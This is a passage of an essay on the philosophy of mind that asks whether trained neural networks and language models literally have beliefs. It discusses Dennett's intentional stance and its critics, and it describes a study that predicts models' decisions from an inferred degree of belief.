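# Can a trained neural network have beliefs and other epistemic states, or does it only look that way to an observer?

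## What is being asked when we ask whether a network believes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer as older programs did. Such networks sort photographs, translate between languages and produce the replies of chat programs like ChatGPT. People describe them in the words they use for one another. When a network labels a picture of a wolf "dog", an engineer will say "it thinks the photo shows a dog", and everyone understands.

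The engineer could mean literally that the network has a belief, the same sort of thing a child has when pointing at the wolf and calling it a dog. Or the remark could be shorthand for saying that, given this picture, the network's output for "dog" was higher than its output for any other label. The literal claim could be false even when the shorthand is true, because those outputs may not amount to a belief.

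It is often hard to tell which of the two a speaker means. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", since the alternative is a clumsy sentence about weights that predispose a program to emit one string in response to another. He does not think such a program has beliefs in the full sense of the word. But Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who report how confident a model is in an answer generally mean it literally. If they are right, much published research contains claims about models that might be false.

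### How a network works

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In a network that labels photographs, the input units hold the brightness of the pixels. Every later unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that keeps it within bounds. If a unit receives activations of 0.8 and 0.5 over connections with weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. A common choice of function turns that into about 0.75, which the unit passes on. The last layer has one unit for each label, and the label with the highest activation is the network's answer. All the units do much the same calculation, so what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights,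 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out.

The network's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them using a large stock of photographs that people have already labelled. For each photograph, the program compares the network's output with the label and computes a single number, the loss, which is lower the closer the output is to the label. It then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Engineers call this gradient descent, and a training run may repeat it hundreds of thousands of times. If training goes well, the network also gives the right answer for photographs outside the training set.

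At that point the developers usually freeze the weights. A new photograph still changes the activations, but not the weights. A simple classifier that mislabels a picture of a wolf will therefore mislabel the same picture again, even if someone has pointed out the mistake.

A language model is a network trained on text. Strictly speaking, as Shanahan explains, it is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that might follow. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers usually then train the model further with scores for whole answers. The function does not produce a reply by itself. A chat program draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete, and then waits for the user. The model's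 context is the text it works from. When a user corrects a chatbot and the next answer is better, the correction has been added to the context, but the weights have not changed.

### Belief and its relatives

An epistemic state, such as believing, being fairly confident or knowing, is a state that we can judge by standards of truth and evidence. A headache is not an epistemic state because it can't be false or badly supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. What one takes to be the case is a proposition, which is what "snow is white" and its German translation both express. Belief in this sense doesn't require reflection, since people believe that they have heads but seldom think about it.

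Beliefs also vary in strength. Philosophers call this strength a credence, or degree of belief, and measure it on a scale from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One standard way to determine a credence is by betting. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open, so her credence that it is open is 0.75.

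The classifier's output for "dog" also lies between 0 and 1, but an output of 0.97 does not by itself show that the network is nearly certain. The squashing function guarantees a number in that range even when the weights are still random, and nobody would say that an untrained network is confident of anything. A trained network is a better candidate for having credences. Keeling and Street think it at least plausible that language models have them, but they find the present evidence inconclusive and warn that current experimental methods might fail to measure credences even if the models have them.

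Saying that a language model knows something doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. One argument that it does is that many models can name the capital of France, so they know it, and whatever knows something also believes it. The last step draws on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Philosophers have found counterexamples to that analysis since the 1960s, but most of the repairs still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the argument and rightly dismisses it as too simple, because "know" can also mean only that the information is there. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) shows how little this kind of possession amounts to with the example of a man who owns the Encyclopaedia Britannica but can't read English. A language model goes further than he does, since the information it stores affects its output, but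 whether that makes the information a belief is still in dispute.

Belief differs from other attitudes to a proposition, and above all from desire, in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire calls for the world to change. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, the mistake is in what he did. If they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record and a desire is like the list, though the two might contain exactly the same words.

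Direction of fit tells us what a network's state would have to be like to be a belief (it would have to be defective when false), but not how to find out whether any state of the network is like that. Michael Smith came close to offering a test when he proposed that a belief tends to disappear when its owner has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to persist and to move its owner to act. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) reply with the example of a driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but never stops believing that the road is dry. A perception removes a belief only if the perceiver believes the perception is accurate, so the test works only on something we have already agreed is a believer. This makes it hard to apply to networks. A network's output for "dog" changes when the picture changes, but that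 doesn't show that the output can be mistaken, since a shadow also changes when the object casting it moves, and shadows don't make mistakes.

### Persons and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett drew a further distinction, between the personal and subpersonal levels of explanation. If we say that a woman got on a bus because she thought it went to Westminster, we explain what she did by saying something about her as a person. We can also describe the signals that ran from her eyes through her brain to her legs, but that account is about parts of her, none of which thought the bus went to Westminster. At the time, Dennett held that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires belong only to the personal level.

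How strictly to take this is disputed. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, defends the strict reading. The gas laws describe how a mass of gas behaves, and molecular theory explains the same behaviour at a lower level. Hornsby argues that no such explanation is available for persons, because an account that mentions only neurons leaves out the woman and her reasons. Cognitive scientists are less strict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites their habit of saying that a region of the brain "recognizes" faces. Some philosophers call this a plain fallacy because it credits a part with what only the whole can do. Dennett himself later defended the habit, arguing that parts of the brain do things similar enough to guessing and believing to justify stretching the words.

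On either reading, the mechanism by which a network learns looks subpersonal. Suppose the woman finds out that the company has rerouted the bus. Connections between her neurons change in strength, but she, rather than any of those connections, discovers that she was wrong. The weights in a network are a simplified model of such connections, and gradient descent adjusts them by arithmetic, so saying that the adjustment notices an error seems as odd as saying that a synapse does.

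The comparison is limited because nobody doubts that the woman's neurons are parts of a person, while it is an open question whether there is a person in the network's case. The answer depends partly on what we require of a person. If a person must be a reflective agent whom others can hold responsible, then neither networks nor infants qualify. Most cognitive scientists require less, and count any individual cognitive system. One proposal is that a capacity belongs to the whole system when it is properly integrated into the system's behaviour, and a machine might meet that condition. For example, we say that someone believes oranges are not green, although she has never considered the matter, because she leaves the oranges alone when we ask her for green fruit.

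### Training, weights and the running system

The word "network" can refer to several things, and a claim about belief may be true of one and false of another. Training is a finite process in which a program changes the weights. "It learned from its mistakes" is usually a remark about training. The finished weights are a long list of numbers that can sit inactive on a disk. The running system applies those weights to a particular input. It has temporary activations and, in a chat program, a growing context. "It thinks the photo shows a dog" is normally about the running system. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, would also include the whole arrangement of people and machines that selects the data and checks the results.

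Could a language model's stored weights have beliefs when nobody is running them? People keep their beliefs while thinking of something else. Harry believes plaid ties are hideous even though he seldom thinks about them, and philosophers call such a standing belief dispositional. Stored weights are similar in that they would produce "Paris" if someone ran them on the right question. Shanahan is willing to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. He has a point, because a stored file does nothing, whereas Harry is busy acting on other opinions when he isn't thinking about ties.

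Keeping these things apart also helps with two common ways of dismissing the question. One is that a network is only multiplying matrices, which is a claim about the running system. The other is that developers only trained it to predict the next word, which is a claim about its history. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) answer both in *Deflating Deflationism*. Explaining what a network does by its arithmetic need not rule out explaining it by beliefs, just as an account of the woman's neurons doesn't rule out that she wanted to get to Westminster. A sceptic who disagrees has to explain why people are different. Predicting the next word can also involve more than it seems to, since the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is the answer to an exercise in logic. We can therefore know that developers trained a model on prediction without knowing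 what it acquired in getting good at it. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the history does sometimes undercut the mental description. For example, a model that reports conscious experiences had many such reports in its training text, and these may completely explain its own.

### The main answers

Some philosophers hold that networks of the right kind can literally have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches this conclusion for language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, because a wide range of theories of belief imply it. The exception is a theory that defines belief by how human minds in particular work. One argument for literal belief comes from interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that, on this view, people count as believers because the hypothesis that they have beliefs explains their behaviour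 well.

Others hold that talk of a network's beliefs is only a useful description. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how well attributing beliefs to models predicts what they do, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models' states are about anything in the way that thoughts are: even if a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris, it does not follow that the model has Paris in mind.

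A third group would grant belief only to a network with something added, though its members disagree about what. Some require the ability to check its own views against the evidence. Shanahan, who cares more about the proper use of the word "belief" than about the metaphysics, requires contact with the world. A plain chat program, for example, cannot look inside a pot and report whether it is full. He thinks we can speak of belief with less caution as engineers give a model images, then the ability to act, and finally a real or simulated body.

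## Belief as what the intentional stance picks out

Interpretationists judge whether something has beliefs by its behaviour, so they can decide whether a network has them without looking inside it. Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view, starting from the practical problem of predicting a chess computer's next move.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett describes three strategies, or stances, that a chess computer's opponent might use to predict its moves. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, someone could work out the computer's move by tracing the electricity from the keyboard through the machine, but in practice nobody could finish the calculation. We mostly take the physical stance towards machines that have broken down, as when we predict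 that a flooded computer will print nothing.

Taking the design stance means assuming that a thing will do what its designers meant it to do. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone with a copy of the chess program can work out the computer's reply to any move by following the program's instructions, if the machine doesn't malfunction.

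By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still do fairly well by asking what the best move would be for the computer, given the position and the aim of checkmate, and expecting it to play that. This is the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. ("Intentional" is a philosopher's word for states that are about something, as a belief can be about the weather. It doesn't mean "deliberate".)

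Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the strategy in steps. You assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Suppose your bishop attacks the computer's queen. The computer has information about where every piece stands, so you attribute to it the belief that its queen is in danger. It ought to want to win, and therefore to keep its queen, so you expect it to move the queen, block the bishop or capture it. You still don't know which it will do, but you have ruled out most of the legal moves. Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen moves in a typical position have any merit.

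The rule for attributing beliefs to people is to assume they believe every truth that matters to them and that they have had the chance to learn. If a man watched someone load a gun, we assume he knows it is loaded, and we would need a very good explanation to think otherwise. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. For example, a drinker may falsely believe there is a snake on the next barstool because he believes, correctly, that he seems to see one there.

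### The argument that some machines believe

Dennett's case for believing machines is short:

1. Anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously (that is, in many different matters) is a believer.
2. The intentional stance predicts the behaviour of some artefacts in this way.
3. Therefore some artefacts are believers.

He had been more cautious in 1971, when he wrote that his definition did not say that such systems "really have beliefs", only that we can predict them by ascribing beliefs to them. Whether to do so was a pragmatic decision. Ten years later he held that such a system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He said that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

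For Dennett, if the intentional stance works well enough for something, there is nothing more to find out about whether it has beliefs. People often say that a network doesn't really believe anything and that we are only taking the intentional stance towards it, which is a reasonable view but not Dennett's.

Experiments can test whether the second premise is true of language models. Goldstein and Levinstein examined whether the models are disposed to act in the ways that belief would require, and found the data inconclusive. Philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise, which is supposed to hold for everything.

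### Lecterns, lightning, thermostats and Martians

Dennett himself raises the worry that the first premise makes everything a believer, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that the prediction gains us nothing, because we already knew it would and made up the belief and the desire to fit.

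Lightning is a harder case because, as Dennett grants, the intentional stance is of some use there. An electrician once told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best, so the way to protect a water pump is to give the lightning a better and more obvious path. But the stance gives us only one or two predictions about lightning, all about paths to the ground, and that is too few to count as voluminous.

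A simple thermostat might have about six beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett points out that even attributing these is generous, because the same mechanism would regulate the water level if we connected it to a tank, or the speed if we connected it to a train. Little about the thermostat itself makes its states about temperature. He regards it as a degenerate case of a believer, different from us only in degree, and thinks that giving it more senses and more to do would make its states more definitely about heat.

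An engineer can understand a thermostat completely without mentioning beliefs. This suggests that we may need the intentional stance only because we are ignorant. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. They could understand us as engineers understand thermostats, without mentioning beliefs. If being a believer depends on the stance being useful, we seem to be believers for one another but not for the Martians.

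Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real regularity in the world. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians could predict each event correctly without seeing this.

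He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask whether her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and tell him to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. To a Martian with no idea of belief or desire, the human's success must look like magic.

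An engineer who calculates a network's outputs from its weights is in much the same position as the Martians. But the Martian example supports attributing beliefs, despite a complete physical explanation, only where that explanation leaves out a pattern of belief and desire.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett needs a way to tell whether a pattern is really there or only seems to be there to someone who finds it useful. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) finds one in the mathematics of compression. He considers a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black squares. A few dots are the wrong colour. One way to send the picture is to give the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. A shorter way is to send the rule and then list the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes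 ten bits, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes 90 bits. Even if stating the rule takes another 100, the whole message is about a fifth as long.

According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. If we printed the same dots as a string of letters and digits, we couldn't see the squares, but the shorter description would still exist. The rule doesn't have to fit every dot, because the description can list the exceptions. More exceptions make the description longer, until the dots are effectively random and the rule saves nothing.

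Dennett's example for belief is John Conway's Game of Life, which a computer runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. One rule determines what happens at every tick. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Under this rule, some shapes travel across the grid, and enough of them can be combined to build a working computer, which could run a chess program. Someone who wanted to predict the program's next move cell by cell would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could just work out White's best move. This second method takes far less work, though it will sometimes give the wrong answer because the program may play badly.

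Explanations of people's behavior can be simplified in the same way. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* gives the example of someone buying a cup of coffee. Explaining the purchase in terms of the buyer's cells would be far more complicated than mentioning a desire for coffee, and any gain in accuracy would be too small to justify the added complexity.

Dennett also holds that patterns of this kind can be causes. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe there is a free lunch. Changing the colour of the letters makes much less difference to the crowd than changing what they mean. He thinks that if we can find a difference like this by varying the sign, we have found a cause.

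This is a good reply to someone who thinks that a useful description can't be a true one. But it only shows that there is a pattern, and many patterns have nothing to do with belief. We can describe a planet's orbit much more briefly than by listing its position at every moment, yet nobody thinks the planet has beliefs. We still need to know when a pattern is a pattern of belief.

### When a belief explains something

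DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models* that interpretationism credits artificial systems with mental states too freely. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) already contained a remedy, the unity condition, which lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together cases that would otherwise have nothing in common.

He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The chemical alone explains the movement in every case, so saying that the animal wants food and thinks there is some nearby would add nothing.

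An animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing or killing, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. These situations have no single stimulus in common, but in each the animal can do something to get food (or, to allow for mistakes, each resembles situations where it can). The movements are alike only in that they tend to get food. If we then see the animal near buried food, we can predict that it will dig, though we have never seen it do so. Bennett adds that we need some reason to trust such a prediction, because the earlier cases might have been a coincidence. The reason could be that evolution kept the animal's mechanisms because they brought in food, or that the animal learns from experience which movements work.

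A thermostat fails the test because one mechanism explains everything it does, not because it is an artefact. Bennett thinks Dennett often relies on this condition without stating it. He also thinks Dennett should drop the word "stance", which makes him sound less of a realist than he is. I would describe the gain differently from Bennett. The unity condition specifies what the many predictions must be like, while "voluminously" requires only that there be many. Bennett admits that the condition is still a matter of degree.

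The classifier from the wolf example meets only part of this standard. Its inputs are varied, because photographs of dogs from different angles share no simple arrangement of pixels. But its only response to a dog is to raise the output for "dog", so a belief would have very little behaviour to bring together. The chess computer does better, because it protects its queen in many different ways in positions that nobody has played before. A language model that carries out tasks on a computer might do better still. If it reads that a file has moved, it might open a different folder, correct a script and warn the user, and a single belief would connect all three actions. Training could also supply the reason Bennett wants for trusting the pattern, since it keeps changes to the weights that improve the model's outputs.

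### Believers who reason badly

The recipe starts by assuming that believers are rational, which people often aren't. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over two cents too little in change. We would normally think he isn't very good at sums. If we had to treat him as rational, we would instead look for a belief or desire that made sense of the mistake, such as a belief that a quarter is worth 23 cents or a desire to cheat us.

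A perfectly rational agent would also believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich imagines Oscar, an engineer whose job is to stop dangerous operations at a factory where there is an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but showing this took a new theorem, which a mathematician proved only six months after the accident. If Oscar had believed everything that followed from his data, he would have known about the danger and done nothing, but he obviously didn't know.

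Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One is that when people are irrational, we give up on the intentional stance and predict them from the design stance. But we can easily say what a man believes when he has miscalculated his bank balance. The other reply is to start with perfect rationality and make allowances for bad memory, poor arithmetic and so on. Stich prefers this, but he doesn't see why we should start with perfection. He thinks we compare other people with ourselves. We understand the boy's mistake because we make mistakes like it. If someone makes mistakes we can't imagine making, we find it hard to say what he believes.

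Stich's account may well describe how we treat one another, but it would be an odd test for a machine. Suppose a network regularly makes errors that no person would make. Stich's account would make it hard to say what the network believes, simply because it is unlike us. Yet an observer can learn to expect those errors and go on predicting what the network does, so I don't think irrationality by itself is a serious problem for the interpretationist.

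### The machine with every answer stored

Another of Stich's examples raises a more serious problem for Dennett's view. Dennett once conceded that we would have to reconsider some "people" if they turned out to be puppets radio-controlled by Martians. Yet we could still predict the puppets' behavior just as well from the intentional stance. If we would refuse to call them believers, Stich argues, then our idea of belief must include something about what goes on inside the believer.

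Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), had reached a similar conclusion about intelligence. He imagines programmers writing down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, and storing them all in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far, and prints the next line. It could talk for an hour about anything, but it only looks up replies, and any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers. Block concludes that of two systems alike in everything they do and would do, one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

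The same goes for belief. If the machine tells us that a restaurant is open, recommends a dish and reminds us to book, we can predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance. Bennett's condition doesn't obviously exclude the machine, since its stored replies have little in common except that they make sense.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if the person typing had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of fifty turns could go in 10<sup>50</sup> ways, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett similarly points out that a small increase in what a brain can do tends to require a huge increase in its complexity, unless it has some efficient way of representing things. In practice, rich behaviour is therefore good evidence of rich processing. But the first premise of his argument defines what a believer is, so it should correctly classify even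 machines we could never build.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument has some force, because a machine with an hour's worth of stored conversations can't respond in the sixty-first minute, but Block could stipulate a longer list.

An interpretationist could instead let the interpreter look inside the system. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts two versions of radical interpretation, the project of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Lewis's interpreter could therefore find the stored conversations and take them into account. This seems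 the best way out, but it gives up the interpretationist's original advantage of not having to examine the system's internals.

Language models don't work like Block's machine, because a model with a trillion weights is far too small to store 10<sup>50</sup> conversations and must produce its replies some other way. Block's example therefore shows that conversation alone can't settle whether a language model has beliefs, not that it has none.

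### As-if intentionality

John Searle's objection is more general. Murphy (2014) quotes his remarks that we say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and a carburettor "knows" when to enrich the fuel. Searle calls this as-if intentionality. The carburettor behaves as if it knew something, but nothing in it is about anything. A person's belief has intrinsic intentionality, meaning it is about something whether or not anyone interprets it that way. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle counts intrinsic intentionality, like conscious experience, among the biological features of the physical world. On his view, the success of the intentional stance could show only that a network behaves as if it had beliefs.

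Dennett thinks that trying to separate real believers from things we merely treat as believers would either go on forever or end with an arbitrary ruling. He also argues that human intentionality isn't intrinsic, because our states get their meaning from what natural selection shaped us to do, just as a machine's states get theirs from what its owners want it for. Bennett thinks the appeal to natural selection is unnecessary. People credited one another with beliefs for centuries before anyone thought of evolution, and he thinks they could do so by looking at how a creature deals with its surroundings.

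Searle is surely right that a carburettor has no real beliefs, but the unity condition already rules it out. He needs a further reason to say that a system which satisfies the condition has only as-if beliefs. The reason might be that the system isn't conscious but, as *AI Wellbeing* points out, very few theories of belief have required a conscious experience to accompany it. If the reason is that networks aren't biological, Searle needs to explain what biology contributes.

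### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to study language models while this dispute continues, which is to describe them as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would attribute to it the belief that it is raining. An interpretationist would accept this as a definition of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. He calls this position quasi-interpretivism.

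The term "quasi-belief" lets people explain behaviour without first agreeing about minds. If a model quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder and quasi-desires to open it, we can expect it to look in that folder. Chalmers answers the objection that models are too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs by arguing that they need only a consistent core, and that they can have quasi-beliefs on some subjects but not others.

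Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the term applies too easily. ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that turned users' remarks back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Whether ELIZA qualifies depends on what counts as an appropriate scheme of interpretation. If the scheme includes something like Bennett's condition, ELIZA has at most a very weak claim to quasi-desires, because a short list of rules for rearranging sentences explains nearly everything it printed.

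Congdon also thinks, rightly, that we must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. An interpretationist will say it already is one. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states will want to look inside the model, and Searle will say it will only ever be a quasi-belief. Chalmers's definition is compatible with all three views. We can predict which folder the model will open without settling the question, but we have to settle it to know whether the model was mistaken about where the file was or only produced the wrong output.

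### What "merely described" can mean

The claim that we merely describe networks as having beliefs could mean that the description is false but useful. Physicists sometimes calculate the pull between the Earth and the Moon as if each were a single point, which is false but often gives a close enough answer. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes this sort of view, treating our conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Dennett sometimes sounded similar in his early work, where he called beliefs "idealized fictions". Later he preferred to compare them with centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in physics. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

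The description could also be true but indeterminate. Suppose Brown and Jones have each worked out what their friend Ella believes and wants. Their accounts agree on most points, though not all, and predict her behavior equally well overall. Each man treats his own failed predictions as noise, as when Brown expects her to order steak and she has the lobster. If neither can improve his account by learning from the other's successes, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about whose version gives her real beliefs. Davidson compares such accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which measure the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. A network might likewise have many definite beliefs, even if some questions about what it believes have no answer. The same can be true of people, so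 this indeterminacy is no reason to deny that networks have any beliefs.

Finally, the description could be true but shallow. If believing is just being predictable in the right way, it can be true that a chess computer believes its queen is in danger, but we may learn from this only what it is likely to do. When we say the same of a human player, we usually learn more, for example that she is worried and could explain the threat. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's rule that we may ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. On a strict reading, the chess computer fails this test. Dennett could reply that we know about the player's worry because we know she is human, and that "believes" gives the same information about both of them.

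## How well belief predicts what language models do, and whose belief it would be

Dennett's argument that machines can have beliefs depends on how well the intentional stance predicts their behavior. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested this on language models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model has a degree of belief about something, an observer should be able to predict its answers to many different questions from that one number.

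### Sixteen questions about each case

Suppose we give a model the profile of a 70-year-old man and ask how likely he is to have chronic kidney disease. We could also ask whether a doctor should screen him, or offer the model a bet that he has it. Someone who thinks the disease is likely will normally say so, recommend the screening and take the bet. If the model's three answers are unrelated, we seem to gain little by saying that it believes he is ill.

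Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were patient profiles from an American health survey. The second set came from Werewolf, a game in which most players try to find out which of the others are secretly werewolves. The model read what one innocent player had seen so far and had to judge whether a certain other player was a werewolf. In the social science cases, it read an experiment's materials and had to judge whether the first of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

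For each case the models answered sixteen questions. Each question was a separate prompt, so a model couldn't see its other answers. Three questions asked for a probability, as a number, as one of five ranges or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One asked only what to do, for example whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also specified when acting would be worthwhile, in one of three ways. Four gave a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%". Four offered a bet that would win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if he didn't. The last four described missing a case as 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

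These twelve questions contain only four different decisions. A bet that wins r points with probability p, and otherwise loses one, gains pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins two points is therefore worth taking if the probability of winning is above a third. The threshold is the same for screening a patient when missing a case is twice as bad as a needless screening. A model that puts the probability at 60% should therefore act in all three versions. If it screens the patient but declines the bet, the wording has affected its decision.

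### Why the number needs restrictions

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z. They inferred it from some of the answers, rather than finding it inside the models, and checked whether it predicted the other answers.

A single number can describe any behaviour if we are free to choose how to read it. For example, we could write the thirteen decisions as digits after a decimal point, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, to get a number such as 0.1011001110100. Anyone who knows the code can recover all thirteen decisions from it. But we could do the same for a model that answered at random, and nobody would call that number a degree of belief.

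Two restrictions rule out such codes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that both must hold for any agent that acts, at least roughly, on its degree of belief. First, the belief must contain all the information about the matter that affects what the agent does. Smolin and Wilder apply this to the sixteen answers, so once we know z, learning that the model took the bet should not further help us predict whether it would recommend screening. Second, the agent's choices must shift in one direction as the belief rises, so a higher z must never make the model less likely to recommend screening. Smolin and Wilder also tied z to the models' stated probabilities, which should average 0.6 when z is 0.6.

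For the decisions with a threshold, they used this formula:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold probability above which one should act. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number α measures a general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the decision depends on which side of the threshold the belief falls.

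Suppose z is 0.6, τ is 1/3 and α is 0. The odds of the disease are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the odds at the threshold are 0.5. The first is three times the second, so the logits differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 1, the odds of acting are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If β is 5, they are 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, to 1, a probability of about 0.996. If z is instead 0.2, below the threshold, the probability of acting falls to about 0.33 when β is 1 and about 0.03 when β is 5. A model with a high β therefore behaves almost as if it followed a rule, while the belief and instructions of a model with a β near zero have little effect on what it does.

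### How well it predicted

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For cases they had not used to fit the formulas, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For pairs of cases that the model answered differently, their main score is the fraction that the prediction put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models scored much lower.

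In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula to two domains and two wordings, then used it on the third domain and the third wording. For example, they could predict a model's bets on social science experiments without having seen it bet or consider an experiment. The predictions remained very accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for the weak ones. This test is the better evidence for interpretationism because a statistician can usually predict a kind of behaviour after seeing enough examples of it, whereas these predictions came from working out what an agent with that degree of belief ought to do.

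Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions, so one degree of belief was enough. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. These models also made nearly the same decision however the researchers worded it. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to bet than to act on a stated threshold.

Passing these tests isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs. A few lines of ordinary code could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease, compare it with the threshold, and pass the medical test perfectly. We would have little more reason to credit that code with beliefs than to credit a thermostat with them. The case for language models is stronger because one system passed in three unrelated domains, working from ordinary prose, and Bennett's unity condition requires this kind of variety.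 But every question concerned a single yes-or-no matter and ended with one answer. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether belief predicts longer stretches of behaviour equally well.

### Studies that found incoherence

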